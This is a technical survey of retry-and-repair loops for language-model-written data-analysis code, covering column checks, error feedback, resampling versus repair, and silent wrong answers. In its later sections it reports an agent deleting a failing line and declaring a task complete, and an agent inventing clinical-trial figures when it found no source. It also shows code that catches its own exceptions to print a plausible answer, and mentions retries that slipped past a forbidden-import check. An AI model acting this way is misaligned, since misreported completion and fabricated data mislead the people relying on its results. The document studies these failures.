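Here `pivot` makes one column per region, so `wide` has columns `N` and `S`, and the program prints 400.0. The schema lists `region` as text but doesn't list its values, so a checker that uses only the schema can't distinguish `wide['N']`, which exists, from `wide['North']`, which doesn't. It has to either reject a correct program or let the wrong name through. The same problem arises when the code keeps a column name in a variable, as in `df[col]`. By default, typedframes gives no warning when it can't determine a table's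 columns, so a report without warnings may mean that it didn't check any column names.

### A column check on a model's proposals

*TabDAG* (Volkova, Kuznetsov et al., 2026) measured a column check on code written by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The system searches for new columns that improve a statistical model's predictions. Gemini 3 Flash proposes changes to a chain of small pandas steps, and each step has to declare the columns it reads and creates. Before running anything, the software checks that every declared input is either in the original table or the output of an earlier step.

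The software rejected 1,558 of 4,549 proposals. Of those rejected, 882 named a column that wasn't available. That is about one in five of all proposals, even though the model was fairly recent and had the list of columns. The rate depends heavily on the table. Half of all the rejections came from a single dataset, whose 93 columns the system labels only `x0` to `x92`.

The researchers also ran the search with ordinary Python code and no such check. Of 3,000 candidate programs, 27.9% failed when run, compared with 20.1% for the checked version. The two versions also differed in how the model wrote its changes, so the check may not explain the whole difference in failures. Each rejected proposal still used a call to the model, and the checked version cost more per search, about $6.31 compared with $4.87. The checked version had a slightly better average rank for prediction accuracy, but the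 difference was too small to rule out chance.

If a step's code reads a real column that the step doesn't declare, the software adds the column to the declaration. If the software can't match a name in the code to any column, it leaves the code alone, because the name may belong to a temporary table that the step creates. Volkova and colleagues leave such cases to execution, which raises an exception if the column is missing.

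## Running the code and sending the error back to the model

Running a program settles many of the cases that a static check has to leave open. If `wide['North']` doesn't exist, Python raises an exception when it reaches that expression. The pipeline can then send the exception to the model and ask for a corrected program. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```python
def answer(question, schema, k):
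    prompt = write_prompt(question, schema)
    failures = []
    for attempt in range(k):
        code = model(prompt)
        output, error = run_in_new_process(code, seconds=60)
        if error is None:
            error = check_form(output)
        if error is None:
            return output
        failures.append((code, error))
        prompt = write_repair_prompt(question, schema, failures)
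    return report_failure(failures)
```

Here `k` is the total number of programs the model may write, so `k = 3` allows the original and two repair attempts. Each program runs in a new process so that variables from a failed attempt don't carry over. An endless loop never raises an exception, so the pipeline needs a time limit. When a program exceeds the limit, the pipeline stops the process and writes the error message itself.

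A program that finishes normally can still fail the form check, for example if it prints nothing. The list `failures` keeps every earlier program with its error. The repair prompt in *ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Site, Erdemir and Eryiğit, 2025) includes such a list, which should discourage the model from repeating a failed guess.

Code that catches its own exceptions can defeat the loop:

```python
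try:
    print(df['revenue'].groupby(df['region']).mean().idxmax())
except KeyError:
    print('N')
```

This code prints N whatever the table contains, and the pipeline receives no error. The prompt in Picariello and colleagues' system, GRACE, forbids silent exception handling and requires the code to record the cause of any exception it catches, but the model may not comply.

### The five orders with two different error messages

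Suppose the model's first program uses `df['revenue']`, and the repair prompt contains the question, the failed code and the error, but not the schema. With only the standard message, the loop might go like this:

| Attempt | Column the code averages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `df['revenue']` | `KeyError: 'revenue'` |
| 2 | `df['Revenue']` | `KeyError: 'Revenue'` |
| 3 | The first numeric column | Prints S |

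The third program finds a column without needing its name:

```python
col = df.select_dtypes('number').columns[0]
print(df[col].groupby(df['region']).mean().idxmax())
```

The first numeric column is `order_id`. Its average is 1.5 in region N and 4 in region S, so the program prints S. The loop accepts S because the code ran and the output is a region, but the correct answer is N.

Now suppose the pipeline adds one line to the same error:

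```
KeyError: 'revenue'
Columns of df: order_id, region, rev_usd
```

The second program uses `df['rev_usd']` and prints N. Both runs are hypothetical examples. A real model might produce `rev_usd` without the list, or choose the wrong column even with it.

The process that runs the code should list the column names when the error occurs, using `list(df.columns)`, because the program may already have renamed or dropped a column.

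Some exceptions supply missing information without any help. Evangelatos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 8*, give an example from a table of weightlifters. The question was whether more than 100 lifters were in the weight class of someone who weighs 82 kg. The prompt showed five sample classes, all of them numbers such as `83 kg`, so the model's code converted every class to a number. It failed with this message:

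```
invalid literal for int() with base 10: 'Open'
```

The table also had a class called `Open`, which did not appear in any of the samples. Given the error message, the model wrote a program that skipped classes without a number. Sending the error back also weakens the privacy of a pipeline meant to keep the data away from the model, because an error message can contain a value from a cell.

### Requirements on the form of the output

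The form check needs a definition of an acceptable answer. Several of the systems in this section took part in a 2025 competition on questions about tables. According to the organizers' overview, *SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025), answers had to match a required type: a yes-or-no value, a number, a category (a piece of text), a list of numbers or a list of categories.

To meet this requirement, Site and colleagues' prompt asks for one printed line containing only ordinary Python values. This matters more than it might seem. Under NumPy 2, these two lines print the same amounts differently:

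```python
print(list(df['rev_usd'].values[:2]))  # [np.int64(100), np.int64(300)]
print(df['rev_usd'].tolist()[:2])      # [100, 300]
```

A program that expects a plain list of numbers could reject the first line even though the amounts are right.

Instead of rejecting an answer, a pipeline can try to convert it. In *MRT at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Hormazábal Lagos, Bueno Sáez and colleagues, 2025), a language model decides which type suits the question and, if necessary, rewrites the answer to fit. A set of fixed rules then makes final adjustments. On the 320 development questions, accuracy changed as follows, depending on which model had planned the analysis:

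| Planning model | Raw output | After the model's conversion | After the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.3% | 61.3% | 60.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.2% | 76.6% | 75.9% |

The conversion raised the weakest model's score by five points and barely improved the others. The rules slightly lowered the scores of all three models, so tidying an answer can also make it worse.

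*I2R-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8* describes a system that identifies the answer type before writing any code, then uses execution errors to regenerate failed programs. The system scored 7.3% higher than prompting a model once. That figure covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much identifying the answer type contributed.

GRACE has the strictest requirements of these systems. It requires a single non-empty dataframe, a meaningful name for the result, and a record linking any chart to the data behind it. Rejecting empty dataframes catches some filters that match nothing. If code selects rows where a politician's name is `Biden` but the data has `Joe Biden`, the selection is empty and the check fails. But if the code counts those rows, the result is a dataframe containing 0, which passes.

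### When the attempts run out

If the last permitted program also fails, the pipeline should report failure. The system that Evangelatos and colleagues built returns the word "Error". GRACE returns a report of what each attempt did, the likely cause of the failure and how the attempts changed.

Guessing scores higher than reporting an error in a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers. For the five orders, a random choice between N and S would be right half the time, while "Error" is never right. But a person who receives "N" can't tell whether it was calculated or guessed, and may act on it. An error report gives that person a reason to check the table or rephrase the question.

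A useful report for the five orders would include the missing name, `revenue`, and the three columns that exist. Someone who knows the data could then fix the problem in seconds.

Sometimes code should fail because the data can't answer the question. For example, a user might ask which region has the higher average profit when the orders table has no costs. Profit can't be calculated from that table, so `KeyError: 'profit'` is accurate. A loop that accepts any program that runs encourages the model to calculate something else, such as the average of `rev_usd`, and print N. The repair prompt should therefore let the model report that the data is missing instead of writing another program.

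### Failures before and after repair

Site and colleagues tested their loop with four models on the competition's questions. They allowed two rounds in the main system and ran a further test with three. The first round is the original program, judging by the counts in their appendix, so two rounds include only one repair attempt. These are the numbers of failed programs on the test set of 522 questions:

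| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 34 | 24 |

The first repair attempt removed more than half of the failures. Site and colleagues chose two rounds because preliminary experiments had shown that further rounds rarely helped. The third round removed another 10 failures, only about 0.5% of the 2,088 questions the four models attempted between them.

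Of the 145 first-round failures on the development and test sets together, the appendix classes 136 as runtime errors and five as syntax errors. In the other four, the model repeated the same text until it reached its output limit, so it never produced a complete program. Repair could also cause this repetition. On the development set, the two DeepSeek models had no such cases in the first round and five in the second.

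The runtime group includes `KeyError` and `NameError`, but also exceptions unrelated to missing names, such as `ValueError`. *TabDSR* (2025) describes another system, which splits up the question, cleans the table and then has a model write Python. On three benchmarks, between 15% and 17% of the programs failed when run, and the frequent exceptions included `ValueError`, `KeyError` and `TypeError`.

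A `KeyError` can come from a missing row label or dictionary key as well as a missing column. The system's main model had only 7 billion parameters, so stronger models may fail less often. In one case from the same paper, another system's code failed because it tried to convert `'3,275'` to a number without removing the comma.

### How many wrong answers come from failed code

The failure counts become more informative next to the number of wrong answers. With DeepSeek-R1, Site and colleagues' system answered 84.09% of the test questions correctly:

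$$522 \times (1 - 0.8409) \approx 83$$

Seven programs still failed after repair, so at least 76 of the 83 wrong answers (about 92%) came from programs that ran.

One uncertainty is that the competition had two subtasks with the same questions, one with full tables and one with samples of up to 20 rows. The paper doesn't identify the subtask behind the failure counts. The calculation comes out much the same for either:

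| Model | Failures left | Wrong answers, full tables | Largest possible share | Wrong answers, samples | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 83 | 8% | 78 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 80 | 11% | 100 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 88 | 11% | 99 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8 | 84 | 10% | 94 | 9% |

If the counts cover both subtasks together, the shares are roughly half as large.

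The repairs cut DeepSeek-R1's failures by 8, which could have raised its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the limit is 3.3 points. The actual gains were probably smaller, because a repaired program can run and still give a wrong answer.

Evangelatos and colleagues measured the actual gains in the same competition. They counted a failure as fixed only if the new program gave the correct answer. On full tables, the results were:

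| Model | Failed programs | Fixed | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 11 | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 4 | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 8 | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 12 | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49 | 11 | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Repair added between 0.8 and 2.3 points. The largest gain in the study came from the samples, where the loop fixed 32 of Llama 3.1 405B's 55 failures and raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8%. Repair can therefore improve accuracy considerably when a model's first programs fail often.

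The small models had more failures but fixed a smaller share of them, even though the researchers gave them up to three repair attempts. After repair, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still had 181 wrong answers on full tables, and at most 38 of those (21%) came from code that never ran. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was at most 5 of 75. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger models probably have even fewer failures left to repair.

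The repair attempts took little compute. For the Llama models, the average repair prompt on full tables had about 2,700 tokens, compared with 19,000 for the first prompt, which included nine worked examples.

### Separate limits for separate kinds of failure

A pipeline can treat syntax errors differently from exceptions because it can detect syntax errors without running the code. In Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues' system, ordinary software first fixes small formatting problems and converts outdated Python 2 code. If the result still isn't valid Python, the model gets up to four attempts to correct it. If the code raises an exception when it runs, the system returns to the model that writes the code, up to three times. The two limits are separate, so fixing a missing bracket doesn't use up a retry that the model might need to fix a reference to a nonexistent column.

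Their prompt also tells the model not to use `groupby`, because the models they tried overused it and often caused exceptions. Without it, the code for the five orders has to select each region in turn:

```python
n = df[df['region'] == 'N']['rev_usd'].mean()
s = df[df['region'] == 'S']['rev_usd'].mean()
print('N' if n > s else 'S')
```

This is clumsy but easier to get right, because the table keeps its original columns. Banning grouping also makes some questions hard to answer, and Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues suggest supplying alternative functions instead.

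In this system, one model writes the steps in English and another turns them into code. Faulty code, including code that raised exceptions, accounted for only 14% of the wrong answers from the best single configuration on the development set. The largest group, 38%, came from wrong instructions, which repairing the code doesn't correct.

In *Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the user draws a diagram in which each box is one step of the analysis, such as loading a table or averaging a column, and a model writes a separate function for each box. The software checks that the function is valid Python, that it runs without an exception and that its output has the expected type. For a dataframe, the type includes the names and types of its columns. If any check fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair that step.

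Some failures have their cause in an earlier step. Suppose the first step reduces the orders table to two columns, and the second calculates the averages:

```python
def select_columns(orders):
    return orders[['order_id', 'region']]

def average_revenue(selected):
    return selected['rev_usd'].groupby(selected['region']).mean()
```

The second function raises `KeyError: 'rev_usd'`, and no change to that function alone can recover the amounts. So after three failed local repairs, Flowco offers the user a global repair, in which the model can change any step but is told to change as little as possible. The output check might catch the problem earlier, at the first function. But the model writes both the expected type and the code, so it may leave `rev_usd` out of both.

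The user decides whether to run the global repair, which suits someone watching the analysis. An unattended pipeline would need a rule for when to try it. Freund and colleagues evaluated the system with example analyses and a study of 12 students, but did not measure how often the local and global repairs succeed.

### Several programs at once

A system can also have several models write programs for the same question and choose among the results, rather than repair a single program. Evkarpidi and Tutubalina (2025), in *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8*, used two models to write Python, two to write SQL queries, and one to answer directly from the table's text. Another model chose the final answer. Their system also sent errors back for repair, but this helped little because at least one Python program and one SQL query nearly always ran anyway.

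A runnable program was therefore easy to get, but the system still answered only 80% of the competition's questions correctly. The model that chose the answer couldn't write a new one if all the candidates were wrong. When most of them were wrong, it sometimes chose the most common answer over the correct one.

GRACE (2026) combines parallel programs with two kinds of retry. Each agent first fixes its own exceptions and violations of the output requirements. A language model judge then reads the surviving programs and their results, and accepts one or rejects them all. If it rejects them all, a new round starts in which the agents receive criticism of their earlier work and must add an explicit check for the cause of the problem.

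Picariello and colleagues tested this on 246 data-analysis questions with Qwen3.6 35B, an open model. The basic version, with one agent and no new rounds, answered 39.0% correctly. Nearly all of its 150 wrong answers came from code that ran and returned a table in an acceptable form. Allowing up to four new rounds raised accuracy to 66.7%, and adding a second agent raised it to 70.7%.

The improvement is far larger than the one or two points that Evangelatos and colleagues usually gained from fixing exceptions. The judge can reject a program for using the wrong column or the wrong calculation, which an exception handler can't do. The versions with more agents and rounds also had more chances to produce a correct program, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the criticism from that of extra attempts.

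In a separate run with four agents, Picariello and colleagues examined 263 of the judge's decisions. When at least one candidate was correct, the system chose a correct one 86.3% of the time. In the 59 cases where all the candidates were wrong, it rejected them in six and returned a wrong answer in the other 53.

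## Whether the error message or the extra attempt does the repairing

A repair attempt gives a model both information about what went wrong and another chance to write the program. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a second try might work even without the error message. Site and colleagues' first repair attempt cut the number of failed programs by more than half, but they report no comparison with models that tried again without the message, so either explanation could account for the drop.

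Testing whether the error message helps requires comparing repair with resampling, in which the pipeline sends the original prompt again without the failed code or the error. If resampling fixes as many programs as repair does, the error message adds nothing.

### How far repeated draws can go

Suppose each program a model writes fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $k$ programs in a row all fail is $p^k$. With $p = 0.2$ and three draws:

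$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

A pipeline that starts with 200 failures per 1,000 questions would end with 8, without ever showing the model an error.

This calculation breaks down if the model makes the same wrong guess every time. A model that has no schema and a question about revenue may write `df['revenue']` in every draw. Here are three sets of 1,000 questions, each with 200 expected failures on the first draw:

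| How the failures are spread | Questions on which all three draws fail |
|---|---|
| Every question fails 20% of the time | 8 |
| 100 questions always fail, and the other 900 fail one time in nine | 101 |
| 200 questions always fail, and the other 800 never do | 200 |

The failure rate on the first draw is the same in every row, so it can't show how much resampling will help. A misspelled variable is probably a slip that the next draw avoids, but a guess based on the question's wording is likely to recur.

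How well resampling works also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. At temperature zero the model picks the most likely token each time, so the same prompt tends to produce the same program and the same exception.

In an early test, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with resampling on a set of programming puzzles, allowing each method the same number of programs. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once, it solved 1.05 times as many puzzles as with resampling. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many. Replacing GPT-4's explanations of the bugs with ones written by human programmers helped more, raising the share of repaired programs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. The models are long out of date, but later studies use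 the same kind of comparison.

### The Eurostat experiment

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) made the comparison on data questions with a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5. In 30 tasks, the model wrote Python programs that fetched data from the public service of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, to find figures such as the gap between female and male unemployment rates. Each task named the dataset, but the program had to select the right country, year and population group, and report the result in the right unit.

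Necula ran every task three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition and 360 in total. In three of the conditions, the prompt included a metadata card, which lists the dataset's dimensions and codes much as a schema lists a table's columns.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Exact answers | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, one attempt | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
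| Task and metadata, one attempt | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Task and metadata, up to three attempts, with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Task and metadata, up to three attempts, without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

An answer counted as exact only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all correct. A silent error was an answer in the required form that was wrong in at least one of these respects. The metadata card reduced the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4.

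With three attempts, the model gave 69 exact answers out of 90 whether or not it received the error messages, though each condition succeeded on 12 runs that the other missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −12 to +13 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit from error messages, or a similar harm. Retried runs became exact at similar rates, 14 of 20 with error messages and 10 of 15 without them.

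Retrying gained 25.6 points over metadata alone, but part of that gain came from the test setup. With metadata and one attempt, 21 programs failed. A safety check rejected 15 of them because they imported `sys`, a real module in Python's standard library that the setup didn't allow. Many of the retries therefore got programs past this rule instead of repairing broken code.

Luck also contributed. The first attempts in both retry conditions used the same prompt as the single-attempt condition with metadata, yet they produced 55 and 59 exact answers, compared with 46. The retries added only 14 and 10 more, or about 16 and 11 points.

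The runs without error messages provide a small check on the $p^k$ calculation. Fifteen of the 90 first attempts led to another draw, so if draws were independent, about 0.4 runs should have failed three times. Two runs did, both for importing `sys`, while no run with error messages ended that way. An error message that identifies the forbidden import may have helped, but two runs are too few to tell.

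An earlier version of the experiment produced a kind of failure that neither method fixes. Its prompt did not specify which key should hold the code in each ranking entry, or how to write the unit. Programs used `geo` where the scoring software accepted only `code`, much like the `count` columns in Harikumar's tests. These programs ran and passed the check on their output, so they triggered no retry. The model scored 53.3% with error messages and three attempts under that prompt, and 76.7% after Necula specified the format.

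### When failed code leads to more of the same

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of the error's content from that of seeing the failed program. The experiment used small open models and 378 short Python tasks. After a first failure, a model got up to eight retries, all with the same temperature. These are the shares of tasks that three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder solved:

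| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed code and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed code and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed code, test output and a request to diagnose the problem first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

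The test output contained the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. Including it raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points over the bare notice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The two smaller models scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower when given the failed code with only the notice than with resampling. For the largest model, the differences between the methods could be due to chance.

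The smallest model's score rises by 12.2 points with test output, but by 18.3 with resampling. Comparing test output only with no retries would have made the output seem responsible for the gain.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency of a model to make small changes to a program in its prompt instead of trying a different approach. Verma measured this by scoring how similar the text of each attempt was to the one before, with 1 meaning identical. Between 33% and 68% of retries scored above 0.95 when the prompt included the failed code, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling.

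A common way to calculate such a score is to divide twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two programs. Applied to the two-line program for the five orders, it gives:

| Change to `df['revenue']` | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `df['Revenue']` | 0.99 | `KeyError` |
| `df['rev_usd']` | 0.96 | Prints N |

Both new programs count as near-identical to the failed one, and one of them is correct. If the only mistake is a column name, the model should keep nearly everything else, so anchoring on the failed program does most harm when the whole approach is wrong.

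Prompt length alone doesn't seem to explain Verma's result. When Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, accuracy did not change detectably. Seeing failed code also did less harm to models that did better on their first attempt. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20.1% of tasks at first, lost 13.8 points, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.9. If that trend continues, anchoring should harm the strongest current models little, but Verma tested none of them.

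Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found a similar pattern on 164 programming problems, with five attempts per problem:

| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Repair did slightly better than resampling for two of the three larger models. But Arimbur used temperature zero for repair and 0.8 for resampling, so the error messages may not have caused the improvement.

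### Results that favour feedback

Some experiments do find that the content of feedback matters. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three very small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks they had already failed eight times. There were 290 combinations of a task and a model, and each got four new attempts with each kind of prompt:

| Retry prompt | Combinations solved, out of 290 |
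|---|---|
| Original task | 26 |
| Task and an instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Task and the tests that the code failed | 15 |
| Failed code and the instruction | 8 |
| Failed code, the instruction and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed code, the instruction and the tests that the code failed | 26 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of whether the feedback's content matters. Both prompts contained the same failed code, instruction and number of bullet points, so the generic advice served as a placebo. Replacing that advice with real test failures raised the number solved from 11 to 26, a statistically significant difference.

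But real test failures only brought the total back to what resampling achieved, because they had to offset the harm from showing the models their failed code. Their advantage over the placebo also held up poorly in other samples. In a sample of 60 combinations, generic advice did slightly better than real test failures. In a later test on 69 combinations whose earlier code had passed some of the tests, real test failures led by only one.

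Feedback may help more when it comes from a better source. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on mathematics, programming and two kinds of puzzle, with up to ten attempts per problem. A model's own feedback added less than five points over plain retrying on three of the four test sets. Feedback from the best available model added roughly 10 to 17 points. That range somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the results to choose the best source of feedback for each model. The gain still fits the idea that feedback helps when it contains something the model couldn't work out alone.

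The largest advantage over resampling comes from robotics. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write Python programs that made a simulated robot arm lift and stack cubes. Software sorted each failure into one of 14 types and added a prewritten instruction for that type, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. Starting from the same 252 failed programs, the model got up to five retries with each method:

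| Retry prompt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Instructions for the failure that occurred | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1% |
| Original prompt only | 68.3% |
| Original prompt, with its rules repeated | 61.1% |
| Failed code to edit, with instructions for the failure | 21.4% |

The instructions recovered 17 points more than resampling, so the information in them helped. It helped even when it did not match the failure, which suggests that the model mainly lacked general guidance about the task. The very low figure for editing failed code is consistent with the model anchoring on that code, but Aphale and Singh also changed the wording of the request in that condition.

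If the guidance doesn't depend on the failure, the pipeline can supply it from the start. In a separate test with 700 new scenes, including fixed guidance in the first prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, success was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the guidance came only after a failure. The wording of the request also differed, so the guidance may not account for the whole improvement.

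Wrong guidance can make recovery less likely. One instruction was to grasp objects at the centre, but one task required the robot to grip a nut by the rim. On that task, the robot recovered from 82.5% of failures with the instructions and 97.5% with resampling.

### What carries over to nonexistent names

None of these studies isolates nonexistent names. Arimbur's breakdown by type of error comes closest. Repair eventually fixed about 77% of the programs that had raised a `NameError`, but only 45% of those that ran and returned a wrong result. The message for an undefined variable could be especially useful, or such mistakes could be slips that the model would avoid if it generated the program again without seeing the message. Arimbur did not break down the resampling results by type of error, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

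*Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar contrast when GPT-5.2 repaired existing notebooks. `NameError`s fell from 51,772 to 498 after 16 fixes, while `AttributeError`s made up most of the remaining errors. The notebooks had no original prompt to resample from, so the results don't show how much the error messages contributed either.

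For missing columns, whether the error message helps probably depends on whether it contains a fact that the prompt lacks. Suppose the schema in the prompt lists `rev_usd` and the model writes `df['revenue']` anyway. The standard message, `KeyError: 'revenue'`, rules out one wrong name, but the model would have the same list of columns if it were resampled without the message. The results from Necula and Verma suggest that resampling would work about as well as showing the model the error.

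The content of the error message matters more when the prompt has no schema. If the model has a 1% chance of guessing `rev_usd` in each attempt, three attempts will include it only about 3% of the time. If the error message lists the table's three columns, the model only has to choose among them. The error messages in Necula's experiment contained no such facts about the data, and the prompt already included the metadata, so the tie there is not evidence against listing the columns.

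Aphale and Singh's results suggest putting that list in the first prompt whenever possible. For tables the program creates itself, the labels may have to come with the error message.

Error messages about library names vary in the same way. NumPy's messages for removed names include replacements, which could help a model that would otherwise repeat the old name, but the message for an invented function offers no such help. For calls to nonexistent functions, Aphale and Singh instructed the model to use only the documented ones, but the documentation was already in the prompt. They don't report how well that instruction worked by itself.

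### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would start from programs that failed because of a nonexistent column. The researchers would sort these failures into two groups, according to whether the right column was in the original prompt. Each failed program would then get the same number of retries, at the same temperature, under each of these conditions:

| Retry prompt | What the comparison would measure |
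|---|---|
| Original prompt | The value of another draw |
| Original prompt and the real columns | The value of the list without the failed code |
| Failed code and a notice that it failed | The effect of anchoring |
| Failed code and `KeyError: 'revenue'` | The value of the standard message |
| Failed code, the standard message and the real columns | The value of the list with the failed code |
| Failed code, the standard message and an equally long note without column names | Whether any extra text would do |

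If the program has changed the table, the list would describe the table as it was when the program failed. The list may not fit a new program that changes the table differently, so the model could need the failed code to make sense of the list. That would be a reason to include the code despite the risk of anchoring.

The score should be the share of correct answers, not the share of programs that run. Otherwise a retry that replaces `revenue` with `order_id` would count as a success.

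With 400 failures in a group, the experiment could measure differences to within about 5 percentage points, assuming that two conditions give different results on a quarter of the failures, roughly as in Necula's experiment. Collecting the failures would take most of the work. Only about 3.5% of the first programs in Site and colleagues' tests failed for any reason, so getting 400 failures of the relevant kind would require well over 11,000 programs. Necula's 397 calls to the model cost about $6.48, and at that rate 11,000 programs would cost roughly $180.

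## Wrong answers from code that runs without error

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that invented methods and libraries are the least harmful hallucinations because anyone who runs the code gets an error straight away, and can fix the code or send the error back to the model. Running code has no equivalent for prose, so a reader has to check every claim. Willison considers other bugs in the code worse because Python doesn't catch them.

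Evidence from questions about tables supports that ranking. In Site and colleagues' tests, at least four in five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were on questions where the first program ran. When the model had metadata and a single attempt, Necula likewise found silent errors in a third of the programs that ran.

Willison's other claim, that running the code makes an invented name obvious, holds only if Python reaches the line, the program doesn't suppress the exception, and the repair makes the line do what it was meant to do. Some pandas operations accept a missing label without raising an exception. In other cases, the model's own code or its repair handles the missing column in a way that produces a wrong answer.

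### How a missing column becomes a wrong answer

The dataframe method `get` returns a column if it exists and a default value if it doesn't. Suppose the model guesses the name `revenue` and supplies zero as the default:

```python
df['amount'] = df.get('revenue', 0)
avg = df.groupby('region')['amount'].mean()
print(avg)
print(avg.idxmax())
```

On the five orders, this prints:

```
region
N    0.0
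S    0.0
Name: amount, dtype: float64
N
```

Both regions average zero, so `idxmax` again breaks the tie in favour of N, which happens to be correct. If the question had asked for the lower average, `idxmin` would also have returned N, but the correct answer would have been S. A person who saw the two zeros would probably suspect an error, but a pipeline that keeps only the last line of output discards them.

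Defaults like this are reasonable elsewhere. If a table has no `discount` column, for example, a discount of zero may well be right. The same default is wrong for revenue, but Python runs the code without error in both cases.

Code that catches a `KeyError` can also drop data. Suppose the orders arrive as one table per region, and the table for region N labels its amounts `revenue` instead of `rev_usd`:

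```python
totals = {}
for region, table in tables.items():
    try:
        totals[region] = table['rev_usd'].sum()
    except KeyError:
        continue
print(max(totals, key=totals.get))
```

The lookup fails for N, so the code skips that region and prints S, the only one left. The true totals are 400 dollars for N and 300 for S. Someone might notice a missing region when there are only two, but one missing file out of fifty changes the total only a little.

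A repair can do the same damage by deleting the line that failed. In the example of the returned order, the program should set the revenue of order 2 to zero:

```python
df.loc[df['order_no'] == 2, 'rev_usd'] = 0
print(df['rev_usd'].groupby(df['region']).mean().idxmax())
```

The table has `order_id`, not `order_no`, so the first line raises a `KeyError`. If the model removes that line, the program runs and prints N, but the correct answer is S.

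Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, recorded an agent doing this. The benchmark's 100 investment-banking tasks took human bankers five hours on average and require agents to deliver finished spreadsheets, slides and documents. For one task, an agent using GPT-5.4 wrote a 550-line Python script to produce a slide about the company Zoom. The script set a table border through `cell.line`, which the slide-making library python-pptx doesn't have. After the `AttributeError`, the agent deleted the line and declared the task complete. The slide's table had unstyled borders, and the work scored 11 out of 100. A missing correction to the data would be harder to notice than a missing border, because it leaves no visible trace.

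A repair may also replace the missing column with a similar one. Suppose the orders table had another column, `rev_target`, for planned revenue. If the repair for `KeyError: 'revenue'` averaged `rev_target` instead, the program would run and return amounts of about the right size, so even a check for implausible values would miss the error.

### Invented data and invented results

If the data doesn't exist, the model may make it up. In another task from Lau and colleagues' benchmark, the user wanted a table comparing several drugs, with sources in the footnotes. The agent noted that it needed a firmer source for one of them, eblasakimab, and searched for the manufacturer's regulatory filings but found none. It then wrote specific clinical-trial results into the script that built the slides.

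To find out how common such failures were, Lau and colleagues had a language model identify the earliest clearly wrong step in each failed run and sort those steps into categories:

| Earliest wrong step | GPT-5.4 | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or spreadsheet formulas | 41% | 41.0–71.7% |
| Faulty reasoning | 27% | 9.4–27.0% |
| Giving up on finding data | 18% | 6.1–18.0% |
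| Fabrication or poor grounding | 13% | 10.5–25.3% |

The 13% may understate how often the agent made up data, because only the earliest mistake in each run gets a label. A run that started with bad code and ended with invented figures counts under code.

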